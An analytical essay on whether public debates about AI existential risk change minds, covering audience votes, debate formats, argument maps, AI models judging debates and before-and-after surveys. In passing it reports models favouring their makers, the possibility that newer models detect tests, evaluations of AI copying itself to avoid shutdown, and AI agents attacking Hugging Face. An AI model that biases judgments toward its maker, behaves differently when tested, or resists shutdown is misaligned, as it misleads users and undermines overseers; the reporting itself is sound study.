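Intelligence Squared and the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in New York, held a debate on the motion "Don't Trust the Promises of Artificial Intelligence". The audience's vote shifted much more than the one in Toronto. VICE reported the following results:

| | For the motion | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room, before | 30% | 41% | 29% |
| Room, after | 59% | 30% | 11% |
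| Online vote | 40% (57 votes) | 60% (87 votes) | None reported |

Undecided voters can't account for the whole change, because the share against the motion fell by 11 points, so at least 11% of the audience must have abandoned that side. VICE's reporter was one of them, having first voted for the bright future of AI and left no longer convinced that AI would save the world.

The online voters reached the opposite verdict. Only 144 people voted online, but chance is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap, because the margin of error on their 40% is about eight points either way. They probably differed from the largely middle-aged audience in the hall, and they were self-selected, as in any opt-in poll.

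Online, 40% of voters supported the motion, close to the 42% of the room who had supported it before the debate, leaving out the undecided. Many of the online voters may not have watched the debate or may have voted early, or they may have watched it all and moved from, say, 20% to 40%. VICE gives no earlier online vote, so there is no way to know whether the debate persuaded them.

The side that lost the vote in the room was probably closer in spirit to e/acc than LeCun and Mitchell were. Martine Rothblatt, who runs a biotechnology firm, looked forward to AI that would replicate the human mind. James Hughes, who directs a technology think tank, expected AI to bring abundance and leisure for everyone. Both argued that new technology had improved human life throughout history and that AI would do the same.

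But their opponents were not safety advocates. Andrew Keen, a critic of the internet, worried about mass unemployment. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought that people had turned ordinary engineering into a kind of religion and forgotten how much AI depends on human data. Someone who agreed with Lanier that AI is overhyped might think extinction unlikely for that reason. The vote is decent evidence that this audience lost faith in techno-optimism over one evening, but almost no evidence of what it thought about existential risk.

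### The advantage of starting behind

The Munk motion began with 67% support, which may have put it at a disadvantage. In *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, the political scientist Lee Drutman (2016) examined 119 of the series' debates and found that popular positions tended to lose support and unpopular ones to gain it. The pattern was strongest in debates about science and technology.

Technology audiences also moved the most. Drutman excluded undecided voters and measured the growth in the winning side's share of the rest. The average gain was 10.3 points overall, with medians of 15.3 for debates on science and technology and 7.6 for those on politics. Drutman suspects that technology audiences move more because people know less about the subject and have fewer party loyalties to guide them. The New York debate on AI moved its audience by 24 points on the same measure, and the Munk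 Debate by three or four. The Munk audience may have been harder to persuade about extinction from AI because newspapers had covered it heavily for months by June 2023, though one debate can't establish that.

His averages probably exaggerate how much debates persuade people, because they count movement towards whichever side won. Even if a debate persuaded nobody, but some people voted carelessly, one side would usually gain a few votes, and that gain would count as persuasion.

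In the 88 debates O'Connell examined, the side in favour of the motion began with at least 60% in seven and lost six of those. Bengio and Tegmark, who began with 67%, may have faced the same disadvantage, but the sample is tiny, and O'Connell found no similar pattern when the side against the motion began far ahead. A handicap that came only from having fewer people left to persuade should affect both sides equally. O'Connell calculated that the odds of such a difference arising by chance were below one in 200, but he distrusted the result because he had chosen the cutoff after looking at the data.

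He proposed another way to pick a winner, in which a side wins if it converts a larger share of its opponents and a larger share of the undecided than the other side does. This reverses the official result in six of the 88 debates, including one in 2018 on whether safe spaces are dangerous. The share in favour fell from 57% to 56% and the share against rose from 25% to 35%, so the side against won. But the side in favour had converted 44% of its opponents and 39% of the undecided, compared with 26% and 33% for the side against.

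Under O'Connell's alternative, sides that start with at least half the vote nearly always win. Converting five people out of 25 gives a much higher percentage than converting five out of 60, and the five in the small minority may be the least committed. Neither rule is neutral between popular and unpopular positions. Choosing between them partly means deciding whether to measure the number of people a debater persuades or the proportion.

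Winners have complained about the official rule too. The economist Bryan Caplan won a debate in which he argued against tighter immigration restrictions, then called the voting system deeply flawed in *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*. He noted that a debater who defends a view nobody holds cannot lose. He also suspects that the most effective arguments are ones the audience has rarely heard but that immediately sound good. Familiar arguments have already affected the first vote, and arguments that take an hour to explain won't affect the second.

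Caplan's theory fits the Munk Debate rather well. The warning that talk of extinction distracts from present harm sounds responsible and fits in one sentence, while it takes longer to explain why an intelligent machine might understand human wishes perfectly and still not care about them. But the theory is a suspicion drawn from debating experience, and Tegmark and Bengio also made some simple arguments, such as that weapons have grown more destructive over time.

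### Undecided, missing and tactical voters

Undecided voters can decide who wins a debate, but some of them may already have an opinion. Caplan cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who doubts that 30% of an audience could have no opinion on whether it is wrong to pay for sex. After the economist Robin Hanson plotted the results of 27 debates, commenters on his blog, Overcoming Bias, discussed the same question, and one noticed that the undecided share almost always falls. Some people may say they are undecided before the debate because they feel it is polite to seem open-minded, then vote for what they believed all along. Their move from undecided to a side would not mean that the debate had persuaded them.

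The first Munk figures add up to 100%, so that audience apparently had no undecided option. Leaving it out prevents polite abstentions but forces people with no opinion to pick a side, and they may switch sides in the second vote for no particular reason.

Another commenter on Hanson's blog argued that a good debate leaves its audience confused, and that people asked for an opinion straight away report whichever side's arguments they remember best. The commenter wanted organisers to ask again a week or a month later. The Munk ballots went out by email after the event, so some voters may have had a little time to think, but the delay also gave them time to talk to friends and to forget to vote.

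People who arrive late or leave early also distort the swing. If 1,000 people vote 670 to 330 at the start, and 100 evenly divided latecomers join them for the second vote, support falls from 67% to 65.5% although nobody has changed sides. The Soho Forum, another New York debate series, prevents this with an app that accepts votes only from people who vote both times. Its director, Gene Epstein, wrote in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that the app often has to reject votes from people who voted only once.

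No app can stop someone from lying in the first vote. A supporter of LeCun could say at the start that AI is an existential threat, then vote honestly at the end and be counted as someone he had persuaded. In an audience of 1,000, forty such voters could create a four-point swing. There is no sign that this happened in Toronto, but at the Soho Forum, the side opposing the motion proposed this tactic in a newsletter before a debate on 8 December, then won by 2.43 points. Epstein doubts that the few subscribers who read the newsletter affected the outcome, but the forum marked the result as open to question.

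Epstein thinks that tactical voters on the two sides mostly cancel each other out, but he still treats any margin below five points as a dead heat. This applied to 14 of the forum's first 60 debates, though the forum still names a winner in such cases. He seems to calculate the margin as the difference between the two sides' gains. At the Munk Debate, one side gained three or four points and the other lost as many, so the margin was six to eight points. That is slightly too large for a dead heat by his rule, but the rule depends on the same people having voted both times, which nobody can confirm for the Munk Debate.

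Zhang and colleagues found that 30% of Intelligence Squared debates were decided by less than ten points, so the Munk result would have been among the closer ones.

In PCMA's *How to Use Debate to Boost Audience Engagement*, the organisers of Intelligence Squared claimed much larger shifts, saying that 47% of audience members shift their opinions on average and that "another 39 percent" change sides. Taken literally, this means 86% of people leave with a different opinion, which is hard to believe when only 16% switched sides in the democracy debate. Perhaps 39% of those who shifted had changed sides, which would be about 18% of the audience, a much more ordinary figure but still a high one for a single debate.

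### What earns votes

In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) used transcripts of 118 Intelligence Squared debates to test whether vote swings reflect more than the speakers' charm. Their model estimates which subjects give a side strong arguments, such as the execution of innocent people for opponents of the death penalty, and combines this with measures of the speakers' language. It predicted the winner correctly 74% of the time, compared with 66% for predictions based on language alone and 59% for those based on applause and laughter.

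The model had learned to identify strong subjects partly from which sides won, so its success might seem circular. Wang and colleagues therefore had people rate the subjects without knowing the results. These raters also found strong subjects more often on the winning side (44% of the time) than on the losing side (30%). This is good evidence that content affects the vote, but not that the winners were right, since an argument can be persuasive and false. The speakers and audiences were also more educated than usual and the debates more orderly, so the findings may not apply to the debate between Leahy and Verdon, which involved shouting.

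How debaters respond to each other also seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues found that winners took up more of the points their opponents had raised during the discussion. In a sample they checked by hand, 78% of the valid cases challenged the point rather than agreeing with it. Winners also drew more laughter during the discussion and more applause at the end. This evidence suggests that Hotz's habit of moving on once Yudkowsky had answered might have lost him votes with a live audience. But the method relied on counting repeated words, and predictions based on features like these were right at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

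### Flags at LessOnline

Audiences can also vote during a debate. On 6 June 2026, Shapira debated a series of challengers at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley for readers of LessWrong and similar blogs. He borrowed the format from "Surrounded", a show by the YouTube channel Jubilee in which one person faces a ring of opponents. Shapira defended three claims for fifteen minutes each: godlike AI is coming soon, people won't align the first such systems with human interests, and even aligned ones would lead to a lethal outcome. Shapira (2026) explains in the transcript that a challenger could keep talking until half the audience raised a flag, and then the next person would step up.

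Several flags went up at moments that suggest reasons other than support for Shapira, although the flags removed only his opponents and he never had to leave the stage. The first challenger, Igor, thought that training a godlike AI might take more power than the Earth has available and did not expect one before 2032. Shapira replied that 2032 counted as soon, which left them with little to argue about, and the flags ended the exchange. A later challenger had just said that the two of them mostly agreed when the flags went up.

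Another challenger, Ishan, argued that a newly built AI has no inclination to kill anyone, so there was no reason to expect training to hide a murderous goal. The flags interrupted Shapira during his reply about the origin of life. He soon told the challengers not to take the flags personally, because some people were probably raising them to object to the direction of his own answers.

The flags therefore measured whether people wanted the exchange to continue. A listener could raise one out of boredom, because the point was settled, or because either the challenger or Shapira was floundering. The producer also seems to have judged by eye when half the flags were up, announcing "a preponderance of flags" without a count.

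The system served its real purpose well by keeping a queue of challengers moving and cutting off stale exchanges. It also let the audience respond to particular moments, which ballots at the start and end of the evening can't do. Because the recording shows when the flags went up, a researcher could identify the arguments this audience had no patience for, but not the ones that changed people's minds.

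## Argument maps and AI models as judges

A vote counts every supporter equally, whether or not they followed the argument. Some people have tried to judge the arguments without counting votes. The Society Library, an American nonprofit, mapped the debate between Verdon and Leahy, and a LessWrong user asked an AI model to assess Yudkowsky's debate with 47F.

### Mapping Verdon and Leahy

MLStreetTalk linked to the map in its notes to the video, and the recording includes a half-minute reference to the Society Library just before the debate starts. The library's founder, Jamie Joyce, had already explained the general method in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 076*). Researchers break a text or recording into separate claims, keep the quotation that each claim came from, and arrange the claims under a question. Each possible answer is a position, and arguments support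 or oppose it. Those arguments break down into claims that can have their own arguments for and against them. In *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, Joyce counts more than twenty kinds of link between claims. For example, one claim can refute, qualify or presuppose another, or be a counterexample to it.

An argument map of the exchange about improving society's institutions would list Verdon's view that it was far too early as an argument against the position that planning should start now. Leahy asked when the right time would be, and his question would go under Verdon's argument, with "not now" as Verdon's only reply. The map would leave out Leahy's shouting, but it would make the missing answer obvious, which a listener can easily lose track of in a debate this long.

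In Machine Learning Street Talk's chapter list for the debate, the part called "AI discussion" begins about an hour in and lasts five minutes. The part on existential risks begins an hour and a half later and lasts nine minutes. These timings partly support the viewer who complained of having to wait for Leahy's argument about AI risk, although the two men also touched on AI under other headings.

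The Society Library doesn't name winners in its maps, because it never labels a claim true or false. Its researchers mark the claims for which they found no evidence, or which they haven't checked, and let readers judge the rest. Scoring a debate by counting the unanswered claims on its map would reward speakers for talking fast. A debater who made thirty brief claims would beat an opponent who answered only the twenty that mattered, because ten would remain unanswered.

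The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, doubts that argument maps are much use, because real disputes seldom come from a single false fact or faulty step. He was once on a panel about why people disagree about AI risk. Its best explanation was that some people put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrust theoretical arguments and expect things to change slowly, as they usually do.

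Those two groups could accept the same argument map and still disagree about who was right. Suppose the case for planning now depends on two claims: that dangerous AI could arrive within twenty years, and that good institutions would take that long to build. Someone who gives the first claim a 90% chance, and the second an 80% chance if the first is true, puts the whole case at 72%, while someone who gives them 10% and 50% puts it at 5%.

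Joyce, who had the AI model Claude rewrite her reply in Alexander's style, accepts that a map won't persuade people who don't want to change their minds. She says maps are for onlookers, such as a council member who has to vote on an issue the next day. That is a reasonable defence, but maps can take a lot of work. The library's map of the dispute over Diablo Canyon, a Californian nuclear power plant, took about 8,000 hours and contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence, or well over an hour each. Joyce says AI now helps the library build much larger maps.

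### Claude's verdict on Yudkowsky and 47F

An AI model is much quicker and will name a winner. In May 2026 a LessWrong user followed 47F's advice to "ask your clanker" by transcribing the debate with speech-recognition software and asking Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 to fact-check it and comment on it. The user described the request as unbiased and posted one answer.

Claude judged that Yudkowsky had easily won on substance because 47F had offered hardly any substantive argument. It found that 47F kept moving between three claims: that Yudkowsky's rhetoric might incite violence, that he doesn't understand language models, and that nobody can predict the future. The first isn't about whether Yudkowsky is right, 47F never argued for the second, and Claude thought the lottery analogy had answered the third.

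Claude criticised both men's conduct. It said Yudkowsky had interrupted and had let 47F draw him into an absurd exchange about whom he would authorise to kill 47F. It called 47F's opening forfeit well designed but found little content behind it. It concluded that the event had produced "almost no signal" as a debate about existential risk.

This verdict is plausible, and Claude did side with 47F on some points. It agreed that he had caught a mistake about the calculations inside language models, and that several prominent publications had reviewed Yudkowsky's book harshly. But some of its fact-checking was poor. 47F had mentioned a paper by Tom Lippincott, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University. Claude confirmed that Lippincott exists but never identified the paper. It inferred that the paper must exist "in some form", and then ruled that 47F had exaggerated its importance.

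47F claimed that President Trump had said he was going to look over AI models before release. Claude rated this mostly wrong too, mainly because Trump had signed no order to do so. But 47F was talking about what Trump had said he would do, so Claude should have looked for that statement. Claude itself noted reports that the White House was drafting orders of this kind.

Other parts of the answer went beyond the evidence. Claude contrasted Yudkowsky's twenty years of thought with that of someone who had "spent a weekend being annoyed", although 47F says he runs an AI lab and had been pursuing Yudkowsky for weeks. Claude also treated 47F's growing rudeness as a sign that his argument was getting weaker. That may have been true here, but rude people are sometimes right, so a judge should assess their arguments separately from their manners.

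### Do AI judges agree with people?

In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues had 23 AI models rate 631 opening debate speeches from one to five. Fifteen people had already rated each speech. Some models agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The stronger models also ranked the speeches in roughly the same order as people did, but they gave lower scores, especially to speeches that older computer programs had written.

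The five best judges then compared speeches by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, with speeches by expert human debaters. All of them preferred GPT-4.1's speeches, including the judges from other companies, and one described these speeches as especially clear and coherent. The speeches may have been better, but no people rated them, so the result could also reflect a bias toward polished prose. Such a bias would count against a debater who shouts and loses track of their point, even if their argument is good. The study also used single speeches, so it doesn't show how well models judge a debater's replies.

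Full debates were harder to judge. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) gave three models the official judging manual and had them rank the four teams in each of 32 competitive debates. On average, the models put a team about one place away from where the human judges had put it, which is only a little better than the 1.25 places expected from a random order.

The models did no better at scoring individual speakers. About 70% of their scores were within five points of the official one. But the official scores averaged about 80 with a standard deviation of only 2.7, so if they followed a bell curve, a score of 80 for every speaker would have been within five points about 94% of the time. The models were OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Opus 4.7 is far more capable than any of these, so the study is a poor guide to how it would do.

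*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people and models judge claims about COVID-19 after reading debates on them. The people were right about 70% of the time, and so were models with no special instructions, but human and AI judges agreed on only about two-thirds of the claims. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree on 58%, so the models were not simply reproducing human judgments. Accuracy can't yet be measured this way in debates about superintelligence, because Yudkowsky's claims, unlike those about COVID-19, can't be checked.

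### Order, length and loyalty

A model's verdict can also depend on things unrelated to the argument. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured whichever side spoke last, and that changing the labels for the two sides could change its verdict. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) had to correct for AI judges that favoured longer arguments or answers in a particular position on the page. These models are old, and the newest ones may not have these biases, but a single answer can't show whether they do.

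A model's existing opinions are harder to remove. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that the judging model's prior beliefs significantly influenced its verdicts on subjective questions. Claude's training data probably included many arguments about AI risk, some by Yudkowsky, so Claude was already familiar with the subject.

Claude's maker, Anthropic, also has a stake in the dispute, though it isn't obvious which debater this would favour. Anthropic sells the kind of AI that Yudkowsky wants to stop companies from developing, which might bias Claude towards 47F, but it also warns that AI could be dangerous, which might bias Claude towards Yudkowsky. Claude's answer cited an Anthropic co-founder's forecast to support what Yudkowsky had said about AI that builds smarter AI.

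In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models protect their makers' reputations. They asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 unflattering news stories. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI answered more favourably about their own companies than about others, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear bias. On a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means complete favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15 and Anthropic's 0.05.

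For each of the four companies, the bias was weakest in the newest model, which for Anthropic was Opus 4.7. That is fairly reassuring about the verdict on 47F, although newer models may just be better at detecting tests. Finke and Casper also found no favouritism when models only graded other models' answers, but those judges weren't told which company's model had written each answer, whereas Yudkowsky mentioned Anthropic by name.

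A company's name doesn't always change a model's answer. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimates whether or not the post accompanying the question was tagged with OpenAI's name. The researchers collected 21,000 answers from each model, while the LessWrong user posted one.

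Other models do respond to names, even invented ones. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred the company associated with whichever identity they had been given. Models told they were a fictional model called Kingo preferred Kingo's maker, which was also fictional.

### A fairer test

A fairer test of the Yudkowsky debate would label the speakers A and B and remove Anthropic's name and the title of Yudkowsky's book. Yudkowsky's style might still identify him, so the tester should also ask each model whether it recognises the speakers. The tester can swap the labels and the order in which the question names the two men, but can't reverse the conversation itself because it would no longer make sense. A second transcript without the swearing would show how much the verdict depends on manner.

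The tester would also need to write the questions before seeing any answers. Using models from three companies, two ways of assigning the labels, four wordings and ten runs of each combination would produce 240 verdicts. If 230 of them favoured Yudkowsky, the result would clearly not be due to wording or chance.

It would still be much weaker evidence than 230 independent judges. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a Georgia Tech team's report on AI debating systems, found that leading models often agree strongly when they judge debates, partly because related models share training data. It also found that their agreement did not reliably indicate accuracy. The tester should therefore ask people who know neither debater to judge the same transcripts.

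Yudkowsky would probably win such a test, because 47F gave the judges so little to consider. The debate between Verdon and Leahy would be more informative, because human reviewers interpreted the same passages in opposite ways. If the models also disagreed, the tester could see which wordings or passages caused the disagreement.

### The anti-debate

Changing the debate format might help more than changing the judge. Liv Boeree, a podcast host and former professional poker player, tried this with what she calls an "anti-debate" between Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who warns that AI could escape human control. Ball is a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House and is wary of heavy regulation. He isn't an e/acc leader, so the event is included as a comparison, not as a debate between the two camps.

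Boeree asked them whether the government should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market and technology executives. They began with an ordinary debate. Each then had to give the strongest version of the other's view, a practice known as steelmanning, and look for weaknesses in his own. Finally, they tried to combine their views or find new solutions.

In an ordinary debate, viewers often can't tell whether a speaker has misunderstood an opponent or is misrepresenting him on purpose. Steelmanning makes this easier to judge because the opponent can say whether the summary is fair, and viewers don't need to know much about AI to follow his answer. When speakers criticise their own arguments, they also reveal which objections they take seriously, which a debater trying to win has good reason to hide.

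The format might have helped Verdon and Leahy. Verdon would have had to explain what Leahy was afraid of, which might have spared the audience much of the wait. Leahy would have had to give the best reason for not planning yet, and viewers could have seen whether he understood it before he attacked it.

The format has its own weaknesses. Some people are good at summarising views they reject, but that doesn't make their own views correct. The search for common ground may favour whoever seems more willing to compromise, even if one side is right and compromise would be dangerous. Boeree called the format experimental and asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum which speaker they had found more compelling, but her post shows no replies.

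## Whether anyone changed their mind

Debates about AI might mainly reinforce what committed viewers already believe, or they might persuade newcomers who have no settled opinion. The same debate could do both. Guests on debate shows are rarely newcomers and usually have a public position to defend, but they state their P(doom) on the record, which few viewers do.

### Guests on Doom Debates

In mid-2025, Shapira told the hosts of another podcast that his guests almost never changed their minds. He said the usual change was zero points, and a single guest had gone up by five. He thought most guests behaved like pundits, defending their egos without showing what would persuade them. This didn't surprise one of the hosts, Eneasz Brodski, who had once defended religion in online arguments. He gave up his belief in God after months of coming back to the subject, with no decisive conversation.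 If that is typical, a survey at the end of a debate will miss much of its effect. A change that takes months is also very hard to trace to one debate.

The exception was Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University. He had already debated Shapira at a conference and had then written out his reasoning. He gave a probability to each of eleven reasons why AI might not cause doom, and together they left a 37.5% chance that it would. That seemed too high to him, so he multiplied it by three discounts. One was for the failure of past predictions that the world would end, and another for the low estimates of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The last was for the apparent calm of AI developers and government officials. The result was

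37.5% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 3.4%.

In his episode *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira disputed Robins's discounts. Robins thought that officials with secret information would have warned the public if the danger were serious. Shapira read out praise from former security officials, including one from the White House National Security Council, for a book about extinction from AI. By the end Robins had weakened the discounts to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which reduce the same 37.5% to 8.4%, and he gave his new P(doom) as 8%.

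The debate almost certainly caused Robins to raise his probability of doom from 3% to 8%, because he did so during the conversation and in response to particular arguments. But the change was smaller than it sounded. Robins said his gut feeling was still about 5%, and Shapira overstated the rise by comparing it to going from 50% to more than 90%. Robins's odds of doom rose by a factor of about 2.8, which would take 50% to 74%.

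Reading had also changed Robins's mind at least as much as talking. In the three weeks before the recording, he had lowered his probability that AI would be aligned with human interests by default from 40% to 15% because of a paper by Anthropic. During the recording, he said Shapira could plausibly argue his probability that intelligence makes an AI moral down from 30% to 20% or 15%, but that he would first want to hear from someone who believed it. He seems to have left this possible reduction out of his final figure, which would otherwise have been about 10%.

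Just over a year later, Robins published *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. Very little of the increase came from new evidence about AI. His probability before any discounts had risen only to 42.2%, which his original discounts would have reduced to 3.8%. He had dropped two discounts and reduced the weight he gave to superforecasters from 80% to 60%. Shapira had disputed these discounts, but Robins doesn't say that the debate led him to drop them. He wrote that he had been politically naive to expect officials to speak up, and that AI developers had since become much more vocal about the danger. The debate may have started a longer change of mind, or Robins may have changed his mind for other reasons.

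The economist Noah Smith is a more prominent but weaker case. In December 2025 he told Shapira that the chance of AI causing total extinction was 0.1%. When he returned in March 2026, his figure was about 10%, and Shapira titled the episode *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. The 10% also covers the collapse of civilisation, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Smith thought in hindsight that he might earlier have put this broader risk at 1%, which would make the rise tenfold.

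Smith still thinks that a superintelligence would have little reason to kill anyone, so Shapira did not persuade him on one of the main points of their first debate. He now fears that somebody will tell a team of AI agents to design and release a deadly virus. He said he changed his mind because of what he had seen AI agents do, other people's forecasts and long conversations with AI models, whose estimates he "badgered" from 1.5% up to 10%. In his essay *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith also attributes his greater worry to AI that writes code, and he does not mention any debate. A conversation at a Christmas party may also have influenced him. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) wrote that he was surprised by how interesting and productive it was.

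Smith thought Yudkowsky's arguments had kept his own estimate low by making him concentrate on the wrong scenarios. If Smith is right, a debate about superintelligence could leave some viewers less worried than a debate about engineered viruses would, however well the safety advocate argued.

The evidence is weaker for Michael Levitt, a Stanford biologist who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2013. Shapira titled Levitt's episode *Nobel Prizewinner SWAYED by My AI Doom Argument* and said that Levitt had updated his views in real time. A change during the conversation would suggest that the debate caused it, but Shapira was describing his own success, and the title doesn't show how far Levitt's views moved. Levitt was still enthusiastic about AI in July 2026, when he told Grove (2026), in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, that its progress had astonished him. He was talking about what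 AI can do in research, though, and could have held that view while also fearing AI.

Shapira has changed his mind too. In a live audio debate in October 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that researchers had basically solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want. Shapira said this forced him to update his view. He also credits David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, with persuading him to worry about "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose their economic leverage without any sudden takeover by AI. Pope's argument made him more optimistic and Duvenaud's made him more pessimistic, but he still puts P(doom) at about 50%, so that number alone doesn't show either change.

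None of these people left e/acc or joined it. The clearest evidence of a conversion would be an accelerationist who watched a debate, renounced the movement and named the argument that persuaded them. A looser standard would be misleading, because e/acc has no membership list and people can drop the label from their X profiles only because it has gone out of fashion.

Reports from viewers are just as mixed. The LessWrong commenter expected AGI later after hearing Hotz, while the viewer between the two camps finished the Verdon and Leahy debate with the same opinion of the risk. An event can change how some people feel about the risk when arguments haven't. The post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who had read LessWrong for years and found Yudkowsky's case intellectually convincing in 2022, but didn't feel the danger was real until a swarm of OpenAI's agents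 attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026.

### The Harvard survey

The best measurement of changed minds at a public event on AI risk comes from a discussion at Harvard in which no accelerationist took part. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

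Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could therefore choose a high range and still have a low overall P(doom).

Of those present, 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across the two. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The second survey also asked how much people had already heard or read about the subject, and the results differed sharply depending on their answers.

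| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Not reported |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |
| All | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 points |

Among the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, as one would expect if such events mainly move newcomers. Familiar and unfamiliar people had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with the rest of the audience. By the end, people who knew less tended to be more worried than people who knew more. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, but that is far too few to establish a trend.

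The survey also offers a test of whether the event reinforced people's existing leanings. If it had, high initial estimates would have risen and low ones would have fallen. Kestin and Soares found that people's first estimates did not significantly predict who changed their estimate. Most of the people who knew the subject well kept their original estimates.

They may have held their views more firmly, though. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale; 31 people became more confident and 7 became less so. Kestin and Soares report that confidence rose even among people whose estimates did not change, which is a mild form of reinforcement. It rose most, by 0.8 points, among those who had known a little beforehand. Kestin and Soares think this fits with people genuinely updating their beliefs, but an hour with a confident speaker could make a newcomer feel surer whether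 or not the speaker's arguments were good.

Chance is unlikely to explain the main result. If the 35 people who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split of 29 to 6 or better in Soares's favour would happen about once in 17,000 tries. The lack of a control group is a larger problem. Without one, such as people who answered before and after an hour on another subject, nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from that of the setting or of answering the same question twice.

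Social pressure could also have raised the second set of answers. The survey was anonymous, but everyone in the room knew which answer the speaker hoped for. Newcomers had less reason to trust their first estimates, so they may have been the most willing to go along with him, which would produce the same pattern as real persuasion. A follow-up survey a month later would have helped distinguish the two, because people have little reason to keep up a polite answer once they have gone home.

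Both authors were on stage that evening, and Soares was the one trying to persuade the audience. Their involvement is less of a concern because the main result is a simple count and they openly discuss most of the survey's weaknesses. But Soares had an obvious interest in showing that such events work, and he might have been less keen to publish a failure.

The audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, its average estimate was 50.5%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The researchers' question did not include the assumption that development would go unimpeded, which accounts for some of the gap. At Harvard, agreement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but it had little room to rise. People who left early may also have been less impressed. Forty people completed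 only the first survey, and if none of them had changed their minds, the share moving up would fall from 33% to 22%, which would still be a large effect for a single evening.

The safety side did worse at the Munk Debate, where Bengio and Tegmark faced opponents and lost three or four points. Soares had to answer objections at Harvard, but nobody on stage was trying to persuade the audience of the opposite view. The Harvard result therefore shows that newcomers to the subject can change their views a lot in an hour, but not which way they would have gone if Verdon had been there too, since he might have been just as persuasive.

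### Eighty hours of argument

A much longer exchange between people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, organised it after a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts had largely failed to persuade each other. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 11 participants on each side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

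The sceptics and the concerned participants had an unusually good opportunity to change their minds. Over eight weeks, they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their task was to find out why they disagreed, so nobody had to win over an audience.

Participants hardly changed their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median sceptic's estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between the two medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The sceptics' arguments only partly explain that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who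 lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had given to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the gap lasted. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

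The two sides disagreed much more about what would happen later. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

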